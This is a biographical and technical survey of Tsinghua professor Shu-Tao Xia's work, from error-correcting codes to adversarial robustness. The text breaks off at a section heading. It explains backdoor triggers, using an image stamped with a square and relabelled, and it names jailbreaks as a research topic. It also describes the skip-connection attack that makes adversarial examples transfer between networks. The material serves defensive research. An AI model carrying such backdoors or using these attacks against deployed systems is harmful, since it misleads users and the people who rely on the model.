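# Shu-Tao Xia's career from coding theory to machine learning security at Tsinghua

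## Education, posts and public statements

Shu-Tao Xia (夏树涛, also printed as Shutao Xia) is a professor at Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School, the Shenzhen campus of Tsinghua University. He trained in mathematics and coding theory and published only in those fields until 2011. He still works on codes, but most of the few hundred papers he has co-written since then are on machine learning, computer vision and the security of AI systems.

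An error-correcting code is a rule for adding redundant symbols to data so that a receiver can detect or repair errors. A crude code sends every bit three times. If noise flips one copy, the receiver can still recover the bit by taking the majority, but the message is three times as long. Much of coding theory is a search for codes that protect data well with less redundancy.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a trained model get it wrong, without changing the model itself. A typical case is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels because of pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

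A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model during training, or by altering the finished model. It appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Xia co-wrote, illustrates the idea with a small black square. The attacker stamps the square on the corner of some training images and relabels them "0". The trained model then classifies any image with the square as a "0", and handles ordinary images correctly.

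### From Nankai to Shenzhen

The dates of Xia's career come from Tsinghua University's *夏树涛*, his Chinese-language CV. He took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Nankai University in July 1992 and stayed in the same department for a doctorate in information theory and coding, which he finished in January 1997. From September 1997 to September 1998 he was a visiting scholar in the Department of Information Engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In January 2004 he joined Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen as an associate researcher, a research-track rank roughly level with associate professor. He became a professor in 2007 and a doctoral supervisor in 2009. (Chinese universities have traditionally treated the right to supervise doctoral students as a separate appointment, hence the two dates.)

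That leaves more than five years, from October 1998 to December 2003, with no entry. *Shutao Xia*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists five papers from 1997 to 2000, all with the coding theorist Fang-Wei Fu, and then none until 2005. Journals often print a paper a year or more after its authors submit it, so even the 2000 paper is weak evidence that Xia was doing research that year. Where he worked in this period remains unknown. Either a job outside research or a slow period in his research could explain the missing papers.

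His professional memberships relate to his earlier work. He is a senior member of the Chinese Institute of Electronics and sits on the committee of its information theory branch. The two graduate courses on his CV, Fundamentals of Applied Information Theory and Channel Coding, cover the subject of his doctorate, although most of his recent papers are about something else. The only post clearly connected to his newer work is his associate editorship of the journal *Pattern Recognition*, which he has held since 2024. Eight of the papers on his CV appeared there between 2021 and 2023, all on machine learning or its security.

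Tsinghua University's *Shu-Tao Xia*, the English version of the CV, opens with two titles that the Chinese version lacks: director of the Institute of Computer Science and Technology at the Shenzhen school, and director of the Shenzhen Intelligent Semantic Mining Technology Engineering Laboratory. The laboratory has some further support, since both versions list a city grant for it, but the institute directorship appears only in the English version. A recent change of post does not explain the difference. The newest papers on the English page date from 2024, and an older copy of Tsinghua's Chinese CV, with papers of about the same age, also lacks the titles. The institute title may well be genuine, but it is unconfirmed and undated.

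### Peng Cheng Laboratory

Peng Cheng Laboratory is a government-backed research institute in Shenzhen that works on networks and artificial intelligence. The evidence for Xia's connection with it comes from the author notes of two papers. The backdoor survey by Li and colleagues lists Xia and Yong Jiang at the Shenzhen graduate school and "also" in the laboratory's Research Center of Artificial Intelligence. *MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how to tell whether someone has stolen a model, describes both men's affiliations in nearly the same words. Jiang is a Tsinghua colleague who has co-written papers with Xia since 2005, first on codes and much later on backdoors.

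Yiming Li is the first author of both papers, so the second note may repeat the first, and together they are weaker evidence than two independent sources. Both papers give a Tsinghua e-mail address for Xia. His CV lists a committee seat and an editorship but does not mention the laboratory in either language. This suggests that Xia held a secondary affiliation around 2020 to 2022, in addition to his Tsinghua post. It is unclear when the affiliation began or whether it continues.

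### Grants and the change of subject

Both versions of the CV list the same twelve projects led by Xia, worth about 24 million yuan in total. Their titles give a rough chronology of his interests but use some technical terms. A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code has a check matrix with few ones, which makes fast approximate decoding possible. Compressed sensing recovers a signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has entries, provided that most of those entries are zero. A locally repairable code lets a storage system rebuild a lost symbol from a few others. In a non-coherent network, the sender and receiver do not know how the nodes between them combine the data.

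| Period | Subject | Funder | Million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Error detection and correction with binary codes | National Natural Science Foundation | 0.23 |
| 2007–2009 | Decoding of LDPC codes | National Natural Science Foundation and Guangdong province | 0.30 |
| 2010–2012 | Error-correcting codes for non-coherent networks | National Natural Science Foundation | 0.30 |
| 2012–2016 | Routing and transmission in the future internet | National 973 programme | 5.27 |
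| Nov 2012–2014 | Semantic-mining laboratory | Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission | 5.00 |
| 2014–2017 | Compressed sensing with matrices from LDPC codes | National Natural Science Foundation | 0.82 |
| Jul 2015–2017 | Content distribution in future networks | Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Commission | 4.00 |
| 2018–2021 | Locally repairable codes, by way of check matrices | National Natural Science Foundation | 0.67 |
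| 2019–2021 | Noise-robust machine learning, applied to securities trading | Shenzhen basic research programme | 3.00 |
| Jul 2019–Jun 2022 | Models of internet behaviour and its anomalies | National Key R&D Program | 1.76 |
| 2022–2025 | Optimal locally repairable codes | National Natural Science Foundation | 0.63 |
| 2023–2025 | Security of facial data on smart devices | Shenzhen basic research programme | 2.00 |

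Six of the twelve projects were on coding theory, and together they cover every year from 2005 to 2025 except 2013. They brought in just under 3 million yuan, about an eighth of the total, while the three network projects brought in 11 million. The sums are not a good measure of Xia's attention, because engineering research costs more than mathematics.

A comparison with dblp shows that Xia's grants tend to follow papers he has already written on the same subject. The first grant titles on machine learning (2019) and AI security, loosely understood (2023), are therefore too late to mark the start of his work on either. Xia and Fu released a preprint on LDPC codes in June 2006, half a year before the LDPC grant began. Their preprint on constant-dimension codes, which suit non-coherent networks, came out in September 2007, and the corresponding grant started in 2010. A preprint on the check-matrix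 approach to locally repairable codes came out in January 2016, and a grant on the same subject began in January 2018.

The machine-learning grants seem to follow a similar pattern. Xia co-authored three conference papers in 2018 on training models with wrongly labelled data, and the project on noise-robust learning began in January 2019. The first paper on his CV with "adversarial" in its title dates from October 2019, more than three years before the project on facial data.

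Xia's papers are the better guide to when his research changed, and they show an earlier, more gradual shift. His first papers outside coding theory were conference papers on semantic advertising and patent search in 2011, a year before the semantic-mining laboratory. A paper on detecting intruders who pose as legitimate computer users came out in 2012, so Xia contributed to conventional security research well before he worked on attacks against neural networks. Work on decision trees followed in 2015.

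None of the twelve grant titles mentions adversarial examples or backdoors, the subjects of much of Xia's later work, though the facial-data project comes closest. Tsinghua University also says he has collaborated long-term with Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance and the insurer Ping An, but gives no sums or dates. One of the backdoor survey's four authors worked at Tencent. The grant list is therefore not enough to establish who paid for the security research.

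### The balance of publications

The December 2025 copy of Xia's CV divides the selected publications into two lists, with 149 entries on machine learning, computer vision and AI security and 55 on coding and networks. The first list starts in July 2016, and the second goes back to 1998. Nearly three quarters of the selected papers are on the newer subjects. The coding list includes about half a dozen papers on internet routing, video streaming and similar topics, and the machine learning list includes several on classifying network traffic, but these do not change the proportion much.

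As of January 2026, dblp lists 110 journal articles and 293 conference papers by Xia, plus 215 preprints, many of which duplicate the published papers. Only 18 of the published papers appeared before 2011, all of them about codes, while 216 of the conference papers appeared in 2019 or later. In 2025 alone, Xia published 30 conference papers and 12 journal articles.

Nobody writes 42 papers a year alone, so Xia's contribution to the later work is harder to judge. He plausibly did half the work on a 2006 paper with Fu. On a security paper with six or seven authors, he could have contributed anything from the central idea to general direction of the group. The author list does not show which, or prove that he supervised the younger authors.

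Xia's work on AI security grew alongside his coding research and overtook it in volume, but he continued to publish on coding theory. In 2025, four papers with his name appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, a leading journal of the field.

### AI security as a label, and public statements

Xia's CV has a research heading, AI安全, that the English version translates as "AI Security". The heading alone is ambiguous because 安全 covers both safety and security. In the older copy, from Tsinghua University, the topics under it include defence against adversarial and backdoor attacks, watermarks for datasets and models, jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model past its restrictions) and the detection of tampered images and video. Nearly all of these involve a person who attacks, steals or forges something. The newer copy widens the heading to AI安全/大模型安全, adding the security of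 large models. It also broadens the topics, which now include hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods with no attacker involved, as well as privacy attacks and attacks that drive up a model's energy use.

Chinese-language web and news searches turned up no interview, talk, signed statement or policy comment by Xia on the risks of AI.

The nearest thing to a policy proposal under Xia's name is a passage in the *MOVE* paper on how a court might handle a stolen model. Li and colleagues suggest an official institute where companies would register every commercial model under a fingerprint computed from the model's files. In a dispute, the institute's staff could require a company to hand over the file that matches its registered fingerprint, then test it for signs of theft. That version of the paper has seven authors and does not identify the proposal as Xia's own.

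## Research on error-correcting codes

### Fang-Wei Fu and undetected errors

Fang-Wei Fu, a coding theorist at Nankai University, co-wrote 15 of the 16 papers that dblp lists for Xia between 1997 and 2009. Xia wrote the other, a two-page note from 2006, alone. Fu worked in the mathematics department where Xia took his doctorate. He may have supervised Xia, but this is not documented. The two still publish together, most recently in a 2025 journal paper.

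Fu and Xia's first long-running problem was error detection, where a receiver only needs to notice that a message is damaged and ask for it again. A code used this way fails only when noise turns one codeword into another. They studied this failure in binary constant weight codes, where all codewords have the same length and the same number of ones.

The six binary words of length four with two ones each form a code. If noise flips one bit of 1100, the result has one or three ones, so the receiver detects the error. If noise flips the second and third bits, the receiver gets 1010, which is also a codeword, and the error goes undetected. Four of the other codewords differ from 1100 in two places, and 0011 differs in all four. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the chance of an undetected error is therefore 4p²(1−p)² + p⁴, or about 3% when p is 0.1.

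The chance of an undetected error can fall as noise increases. For the code made up of the five words of length five that contain a single one, this chance is 4p²(1−p)³, where p is the probability that a bit is flipped. It is 13.8% at p = 0.4 but only 12.5% at p = 0.5, where the received bits are pure noise. Fu and Xia (1998), in *Binary constant-weight codes for error detection*, gave a condition that a constant weight code must meet to avoid such reversals. Fu, Kløve and Xia (2000), in *The undetected error probability threshold of m-out-of-n codes*, studied codes that contain every word of a given length and weight. Only a few small codes of this kind keep the chance at or below its value at p = 0.5 for all noise levels, so the paper bounds the range of p in which the chance stays below that value. For the five-word code, that range ends at about 0.305.

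The later papers concern how small the probability of an undetected error can be. *The Probability of Undetected Error for Binary Constant-Weight Codes* (Xia, Fu and colleagues, 2005) derives two lower bounds that improve on older ones in some cases. *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Undetected Error* (Xia, Fu and Ling, 2006) proves a new bound and shows that a code reaches it if and only if the code comes from a certain kind of t-design. A t-design is a family of equal-sized sets, called blocks, in which every choice of t points lies in the same number of blocks. If that number is one, the design is a Steiner system.

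The smallest familiar case has seven points and seven blocks of three, and every pair of points lies in exactly one block. If each block becomes a codeword with ones at its three points, any two codewords differ in four places. At noise level p, the chance of an undetected error is 6p⁴(1−p)³, or about 1 in 2,300 at p = 0.1. The 2006 theorem, which settled a conjecture from the group's earlier work, implies that no other set of seven words of this length and weight has a lower chance of undetected error at any noise level up to p = 0.5.

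Xia and Fu (2007) extended the result to larger alphabets in *Undetected error probability of q-ary constant weight codes*. They counted how often pairs of codewords agree on a chosen set of nonzero positions. The undetected-error probability is a sum of such counts with non-negative multipliers. The counts, and therefore the probability, are smallest when the codewords cover all the sets equally often, as the blocks of a design do.

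Xia did some of this work without Fu. *Bounds of Undetected Error Probability for Binary Constant Weight Codes* (Xia and Jiang, 2006) improved a lower bound by Fu, Kløve and Wei and corrected errors in some of their 2003 results on upper bounds.

### Fast decoding and pseudo-codewords

Correcting errors is harder than detecting them, because the receiver must determine which codeword the sender transmitted. The best possible method, maximum-likelihood decoding, chooses the codeword most likely to have produced the received signal. Each bit gets a score, which is negative if the received value looks like a one and positive if it looks like a zero. The most likely codeword is the one with the lowest total score over the positions where it has a one. A code that carries 1,000 bits of information has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ codewords, so trying them all is infeasible.

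Linear programming offers a way round this. It minimises a linear function over a region with flat sides, and it can always find an optimum at a corner. If the region were the smallest convex one containing all the codewords, its corners would be the codewords and the answer would be exact. That region usually has far too many sides to write down, so Feldman, Wainwright and Karger introduced a decoder that uses a larger one. Each row of the check matrix specifies a set of bits whose sum must be even. For each row, the decoder forms the convex region spanned by all the 0/1 vectors that satisfy it, then keeps the points common to all these regions. Each row of an LDPC code's check matrix has few ones, so the description stays short. But the larger region has some extra corners with fractional entries, and the decoder may stop at one of them.

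In *Minimum Pseudo-Weight and Minimum Pseudo-Codewords of LDPC Codes*, a preprint that appeared in print in January 2008, Xia and Fu (2006) worked out when these extra corners do little harm. By symmetry, we can assume that the sender transmitted all zeros. The possible wrong answers then correspond to pseudo-codewords, which are vectors of non-negative numbers where no entry in any check exceeds the sum of the other entries in that check. Every true codeword is a pseudo-codeword, and so is any positive multiple of it.

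Some pseudo-codewords are more dangerous than others. Suppose that the channel adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to signals of size one. The decoder prefers a pseudo-codeword x to the all-zero word when the noise, added up with the entries of x as multipliers, outweighs the sum of those entries. That noise total has standard deviation σ times the square root of the sum of the squared entries. What matters is therefore the ratio

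pseudo-weight = (sum of the entries)² / (sum of their squares).

The larger the pseudo-weight, the rarer the mistake. For a true codeword, the ratio is simply the number of ones.

Kelley, Sridhara, Xu and Rosenthal had already found a lower bound on the pseudo-weight for matrices in which no two columns share ones in more than one row. The bound depends on the smallest number of ones in a column, γ, and on the length of the shortest cycle in the graph that links bits to checks. When that cycle has length six, the bound is γ + 1. Xia and Fu's main result is that a pseudo-codeword meets the bound only if it is a multiple of a true codeword.

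The six-cycle case has a short proof. The pseudo-codeword can be scaled so that its entries sum to 1. Each entry appears in at least γ checks, and in each of them it is at most the sum of the others. No other position occurs in more than one of these checks, so adding γ of the inequalities shows that γ times the entry is at most 1 minus the entry. Each entry is therefore at most 1/(γ + 1), and so is the sum of the squares, which gives the bound. If the bound holds with equality, all the nonzero entries are equal, and a further count shows that the vector satisfies every check.

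Therefore, if a code's lightest codewords meet the bound, every fractional pseudocodeword is heavier than they are. Linear programming decoding is then asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its error probability to that of maximum-likelihood decoding tends to 1 as the signal-to-noise ratio grows.

The paper illustrates this with a [7,3,4] code, whose codewords are seven bits long, carry three bits of information and differ from each other in at least four positions. The rows of its check matrix are 1101000 and the six cyclic shifts of it. Every column has three ones, so the bound is 4. The entries of the codeword (1,0,1,1,1,0,0) sum to 4, as do their squares, so its pseudo-weight is 16/4 = 4.

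The vector (1,2,1,1,1,2,2) satisfies every check. For example, the first check covers positions 1, 2 and 4, where the entries are 1, 2 and 1, and the largest entry may equal but not exceed the sum of the other two. Dividing the vector by three gives a corner of the decoder's region that no sender could have transmitted, because its entries are one third and two thirds. The vector's pseudo-weight is 10²/16 = 6.25. Up to scaling, the pseudo-codewords that matter are the seven shifts of the codeword and the seven shifts of this vector.

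The codewords are therefore the nearest alternatives to the all-zero word. When the noise variance is a tenth of the signal power, noise is nearly 100,000 times more likely to make a given codeword score better than the all-zero word than to make a given fractional vector do so. At that noise level, the best decoder would also make almost all of the fast decoder's mistakes.

A second theorem covers matrices whose columns overlap more. If any two columns share at most λ ones and λ divides γ, the bound becomes γ/λ + 1, again with equality only for multiples of codewords. The results extend beyond small examples, since one code that meets this bound has length 511 and carries 448 bits of information.

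The guarantee covers only channels with very little noise, not moderate noise. It also depends on the choice of check matrix, and good matrices can be large. The example uses seven rows for the seven-bit code, although four would define it. For Hamming codes, the paper's matrix has 2^r − 1 rows, although r rows would be enough to define the code. Xia and Fu left open whether every binary linear code has a check matrix that makes this kind of decoding asymptotically optimal.

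### Check matrices in compressed sensing

In compressed sensing, each measurement is a weighted sum of the signal's entries, and the measurement matrix holds the weights. Random matrices work well in theory, but a fixed matrix of zeros and ones with few ones per column, such as the parity-check matrix of an LDPC code, is easier to store and faster to use.

Two signals give the same measurements if their difference v gives zero in every row of the measurement matrix. If the matrix contains only 0s and 1s, no entry of v can exceed, in absolute value, the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row. The absolute values of v therefore form a pseudo-codeword, and by the six-cycle argument none of them exceeds 1/(γ + 1) of their sum. A standard recovery method picks the candidate signal with the smallest sum of absolute values. It succeeds for every signal with k nonzero entries if no k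 of the absolute values in any such v add up to half of their sum. This holds whenever k is less than (γ + 1)/2.

Finite geometry provides suitable matrices because any two points lie on only one common line. A finite plane with 16 points on each line has 256 points. Using the points as columns and the lines in eight of the 17 directions as rows gives a matrix with 128 rows and eight ones per column. This matrix recovers any signal of 256 entries with up to four nonzero ones. Four is few for 128 measurements, but the guarantee covers the worst case, and the matrix may recover typical signals with more nonzero entries.

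Xia, Xin-Ji Liu, Yong Jiang and Hai-Tao Zheng published *Deterministic Constructions of Binary Measurement Matrices From Finite Geometry* in 2015. dblp dates the preprint to January 2013, a year before Xia's grant on measurement matrices from LDPC codes began. The preprint's title also includes the word "sparks". The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, and the minimum distance of a code is the spark of its check matrix. Liu, Xia and Fu published a paper on recovery guarantees for binary matrices in 2017.

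### Locally repairable codes

The same fact about dependent columns is central to Xia's work on data storage. Large storage systems routinely lose disks. Keeping three copies of everything makes repair easy but triples the storage. A Reed–Solomon code needs much less storage. It turns k packets of data into n stored packets, any k of which are enough to recover the rest. But rebuilding a single lost packet then requires reading k others. A locally repairable code reduces that number to r, which is much smaller than k. Microsoft's Azure storage and a file system at Facebook have used such codes.

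Local repair comes at the expense of some protection. If d is the minimum distance, the code survives any d − 1 losses, and the Singleton-like bound says that

d ≤ n − k − ⌈k/r⌉ + 2,

where ⌈k/r⌉ is k/r rounded up. When r = k, this becomes the ordinary Singleton bound, n − k + 1, which Reed–Solomon codes reach.

Hao and Xia (2016), in *Bounds and Constructions of Locally Repairable Codes*, derived the bound from the check matrix. The bound was already known, but earlier proofs used quite different tools, including a theorem from graph theory. A symbol is repairable from r others exactly when some check covers it and involves at most r + 1 symbols. Hao and Xia therefore put enough of these short checks at the top of the matrix to cover every symbol, and the remaining checks below.

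The bound follows from deleting about k/r of the short checks, along with every column they touch. The remaining columns have nonzero entries only in the remaining rows, so any set of one more column than there are rows left must be linearly dependent, which caps the distance. The argument needs a small adjustment when r divides k. The same deletion also yields a sharper bound by Cadambe and Mazumdar that accounts for alphabet size. This matters because binary codes usually cannot reach the Singleton-like bound.

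The approach also shows how to build good codes. One of Hao and Xia's constructions, with r = 3 and n = 8, gives k = 4 and d = 4. The code is optimal because d equals the bound, 8 − 4 − 2 + 2 = 4. In one version, the symbols are the numbers 0 to 4, with arithmetic modulo 5. Two short checks require the first four symbols and the last four to sum to zero separately. Two longer checks each require a weighted sum of all eight symbols to be zero. One uses the weights 0, 1, 2, 3 in each half, and the other uses their squares.

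The word 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 satisfies all four checks. If the first symbol is lost, the system reads 2, 3 and 4, which sum to 9, so the missing symbol must be 1 to bring the total to 10. If two symbols are lost from the same half, the short check is not enough and the system must use the longer ones. It can recover from any three losses. A Reed–Solomon code of the same size can recover from any four, but it reads four symbols for every repair.

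That saving is small, but it is greater for larger codes. With r = 7 and n = 16, the same construction stores 12 symbols of data and can still recover from any three losses. Repairing one lost symbol takes seven reads, compared with 12 for Reed–Solomon.

Jie Hao, the preprint's first author, was then at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen. The 2020 journal version has six authors, including Fu and Bin Chen. One of Hao and Xia's constructions has no upper limit on distance, but its alphabet grows exponentially with the code's length. Their constructions with smaller alphabets go up to distance 5, and they suggested a computer search for short codes with larger distances. Chen, Weijun Fang, Xia, Hao and Fu published new bounds and constructions for distances 5 and 6 in January 2021.

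Most of Xia's papers on locally repairable codes have Hao, Chen or Fang as first author. Chen's name also appears on many of Xia's machine-learning papers. Whether Xia supervised any of the three is unconfirmed.

### Coding papers of 2024 and 2025

Fang was first author of two of Xia's 2024 papers in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*. One continues the work on optimal locally repairable codes with small r. The other also covers MDS array codes, in which each disk stores a column of symbols and the data can be recovered from any k columns. Hao was first author of a third 2024 journal paper, on optimal locally repairable codes over a three-symbol alphabet.

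Array codes can reduce the data read when repairing a failed disk without weakening protection against disk loss. The system contacts more disks but reads less from each. Suppose that four disks hold two symbols each and that any two disks suffice to recover the data. If one disk fails, the simplest repair reads all four symbols from two of the others, while a well-designed code reads only three, one from each surviving disk. Of the four 2025 papers in the same journal, one constructs array codes with the least possible repair traffic, and another covers fast encoding and decoding. The third is about message authentication for several receivers, and the fourth is about the weights of a classical family of codes.

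Xia has also returned to LDPC decoding, now in combination with machine learning. Tsinghua University lists neural decoding and the use of AI to search for codes among his current topics. In 2024, Xia, Chen, Jiang and two others presented a conference paper on LDPC decoders modelled on neural belief propagation, which trains the multipliers in a standard decoding algorithm like the weights of a neural network.

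## The move into machine learning and adversarial robustness

### Decision trees and random forests

Yisen Wang co-wrote many of the papers through which Xia moved into machine learning. Their first joint paper on Tsinghua University's list of Xia's selected publications, from March 2016, is about coding for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Their conference paper on random forests followed four months later.

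A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 60. Each test splits the training examples into groups, and the learning algorithm chooses the test that leaves the groups least mixed. The usual measure of mixture is Shannon entropy, the central quantity of information theory. It is zero when a group contains a single class and highest when the classes are equally common.

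In 2017 Wang, Xia and Jia Wu published a splitting rule based on Tsallis entropy, a more general measure:

S_q = (1 − Σ pᵢ^q) / (q − 1),

where pᵢ is the share of class i in the group and q is a number that the user chooses. As q approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. At q = 2 it is the Gini index, another common splitting measure.

The choice of q can change the tree. Suppose a group has 50 examples of each of two classes. One question splits it into two groups, one with 40 examples of the first class and 10 of the second, and the other with 10 and 40. Another question separates out 25 examples of one class and leaves the other 25 with all 50 of the second class. The rule picks the question with the lower average entropy, which is the second question under Shannon entropy (0.69 bits against 0.72) and the first when q = 2 (0.320 against 0.333). Adjusting q fits the rule to the data.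 The paper's title also calls the method "less-greedy". A greedy algorithm picks each question without considering the ones that will follow.

A random forest combines the votes of many randomised decision trees. The forests that worked best in practice were hard to analyse, and the variants proven consistent (their error approaches the lowest possible as the data grow) tended to be less accurate. The 2016 paper, by Wang, Xia and three others, introduced Bernoulli random forests to close this gap. Coin flips decide how each tree chooses its features and split points, which adds enough randomness for a proof but still lets the data guide most of the tree. A journal version followed in 2018.

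Entropy is used in both coding theory and decision trees, which suggests a continuity in Xia's work, but this is an interpretation of the papers and not Xia's own account. An older list from Tsinghua University gives it some support by grouping the papers on compressed sensing and machine learning under one heading, "machine learning, sparse representation and applications", though this may only have been a convenient way to file them.

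### Wrong labels, and the first adversarial papers

James Bailey and Xingjun Ma first appear on the list in February 2017, as co-authors with Wang and Xia of a paper on measuring correlation. In 2018 the four published two papers with other co-authors on training on wrongly labelled data. Bailey and Ma were both at the University of Melbourne in early 2020.

Large training sets nearly always contain labelling mistakes. A neural network tends to learn the general patterns first, but with enough training it can memorise the mistakes as well, and its accuracy on new data falls. *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, with Ma as first author, tracks the number of dimensions that the network's representation of the data locally fills, because this number tends to rise when memorisation begins. *Iterative Learning with Open-Set Noisy Labels*, with Wang as first author, deals with examples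 whose true class is not among the available labels, such as a photograph of a horse in a collection where the only labels are "cat" and "dog". Relabelling cannot fix such an example, so the training procedure has to find it and reduce its influence.

Ma, Wang and Bailey were already working on adversarial examples without Xia. They co-wrote a 2018 conference paper which found that adversarial examples also occupy more dimensions inside a network, and a 2019 paper on adversarial training. Xia's first listed paper on adversarial examples, from October 2019, described a defence that cleans up images before the model classifies them. Yang Bai was the first author and Wang was a co-author.

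Seven such papers followed in 2020. Wang co-wrote three of them, and Bin Chen, Xia's co-author on locally repairable codes, co-wrote three others. Xia probably came to the subject through his co-authors, and Wang seems the most likely to have introduced him to it.

### Skip connections and transferred attacks

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can build adversarial examples on a different model and hope they also fool the target. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, found that a common design feature makes this easier. A skip connection is a shortcut that carries a block's input, x, around the block and adds it to the block's output, f(x). The gradient, which shows how small changes to the image would affect the model's error, can travel back through the shortcut or through f. Giving more weight to the shortcuts produces examples that are less specific to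 the model they were built on.

In tests on 5,000 photographs, examples built on one network (DenseNet-201) fooled another (Inception V3) 65% of the time, up from 36% with a standard attack. Against a version of Inception hardened by a form of adversarial training, the rate rose from 18% to 41%. Wu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts expose low-level features that different networks share, but did not test this directly. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extends the finding, but it presents the same attack as its own proposal, so it appears to continue the work rather than check it independently.

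Dongxian Wu, the first author, was then at Tsinghua and Peng Cheng Laboratory, as was Xia, and Wang was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. By March 2021, Wang had moved to Peking University, and Ma, who later co-wrote a backdoor paper with Yiming Li, had moved to Deakin University. Bai was at the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute. It is unconfirmed where they work now and whether Xia supervised Wang, Wu or Bai.

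### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial training was the most effective known defence at the time. The training program repeatedly alters images to make the current model misclassify them, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it learns) so that it classifies the altered images correctly. The main weakness is that the model's resistance to such attacks carries over poorly to new images.

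Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured the gap between training and test accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. (Tsinghua's list gives the title as "Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Adversarial Training".) The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. After 200 passes through the training data, a ResNet-18 network correctly classified 84% of the attacked training images but only 43% of the attacked test images. In ordinary training, the gap is below ten percentage points.

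Wu, Xia and Wang linked this gap to how much the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does, rises when the weights change slightly. The loss is flat around the current weights if it barely rises and sharp if it rises steeply. To measure flatness, they moved the weights in a random direction, made new adversarial images to attack the altered model and recorded the loss. Two earlier groups had reused images made for the original weights. Those images are less effective against the altered model, so the groups underestimated the loss and found no clear link between flatness and the gap.

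With fresh attacks, the link between a flat loss and a small gap was visible. The loss stayed flat and the gap small until about epoch 103, when test results were best. After that, the loss became sharper as the gap widened. The same pattern appeared with other networks and datasets. Across four improved versions of adversarial training, a flatter loss also went with a smaller gap.

Stopping the training early gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but not the best test result, because the network had reached only about 60% accuracy on the attacked training images. The aim was therefore to keep the loss flat while training for the full 200 passes.

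#### Two nested worst cases

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. The new method, adversarial weight perturbation, adds a worst case over the weights:

minimise over w: max over v [ average over i of max over xᵢ′ of loss(w + v; xᵢ′, yᵢ) ].

Here w is the weights, v is a small change to them, xᵢ′ is an altered version of image i, and yᵢ is that image's correct label. The inner maximum is taken separately for each image. The outer maximum is taken over a single change to the weights that increases the loss most across all the images together, so the two cannot be swapped.

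The change to each layer's weights is limited to a fraction γ of their norm, typically 0.5%. The limit is relative rather than fixed because many networks give the same outputs when one layer's weights are multiplied by ten and the next layer's are divided by ten.

Suppose a model has a single weight with two candidate settings. The first has a loss of 0.10, which jumps to 0.60 if the weight shifts slightly. The second has a loss of 0.20, which rises only to 0.21. The new method selects the second setting rather than the first, which ordinary adversarial training would select.

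One training update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of images and alter each one, in ten small steps, to raise the model's loss.
2. Keep the altered images fixed and shift the weights, in one step, in the direction that most raises the average loss on the batch. Scale the shift back if it exceeds the limit for any layer.
3. At the shifted weights, work out which adjustment would lower the loss on the altered images.
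4. Undo the shift and apply that adjustment to the original weights.

Training therefore updates the original weights, but in a direction calculated at nearby weights that perform worse. This adds about 8% to the training time. Taking more steps to find the weight shift, or alternating several times between altering the images and the weights, brought little further benefit.

Wu, Xia and Wang also offered a theoretical argument. A known bound on a classifier's error includes the average rise in loss when random noise shifts the weights. The worst rise is at least as large as the average, so limiting the worst rise should limit the average. The argument is loose because the noise in the bound can fall well outside the small region the method searches.

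The experiments are more convincing. Raising γ made the loss flatter and the gap smaller, as intended, but at 2% the network became harder to train and did worse on both training and test images. Random shifts had to be about 200 times as large to flatten the loss by a similar amount, and at that size they damaged the training.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

On ResNet-18, plain adversarial training peaked at 52.8% accuracy on attacked test images and ended at 44.4%, averaged over five runs. With weight perturbation, accuracy peaked at 55.4% and ended at 54.7%. Saving the plain model at its peak would therefore close most of the ten-point gap at the end. Weight perturbation still beat that saved model by 2.6 points, a larger gain than the other techniques in the comparison achieved, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 82.0%.

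The table shows the results for larger networks under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks for exposing defences that only seem strong. TRADES balances accuracy on ordinary images against resistance to attack, and MART gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong. The last two methods use additional data.

| Training method | Attacked images: without → with weight perturbation (%) | Unaltered images: without → with (%) |
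|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60 → 54.04 | 86.07 → 85.57 |
| TRADES | 53.08 → 56.17 | 84.65 → 85.36 |
| MART | 51.10 → 54.23 | 84.17 → 84.43 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 → 57.39 | 87.89 → 88.33 |
| RST | 59.53 → 60.05 | 89.69 → 88.25 |

Every method improved on attacked images, by between half a point and about three points, and three of the five also improved slightly on unaltered images. In 2020 these results put the method first on AutoAttack's public ranking, both with and without extra data. But even the best model failed on about 40% of the attacked images. The paper warns against "overoptimism about AI safety" and notes that its tests cover only known kinds of attack.

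There is little later evidence on the method. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that small changes to the weights help and large ones hurt, which agrees with the original experiments. It is unclear how the method compares with the defences of 2025 and 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retested plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART with various additions, but weight perturbation was not one of those additions.

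The old scores also can't be compared directly with the new ones. Gonçalves and colleagues report 48.18% for plain adversarial training, compared with 52.60% in the 2020 paper, although both used the same type of network and AutoAttack. This gap between the two baselines is larger than any gain in the table.

### Channel-wise activation suppressing

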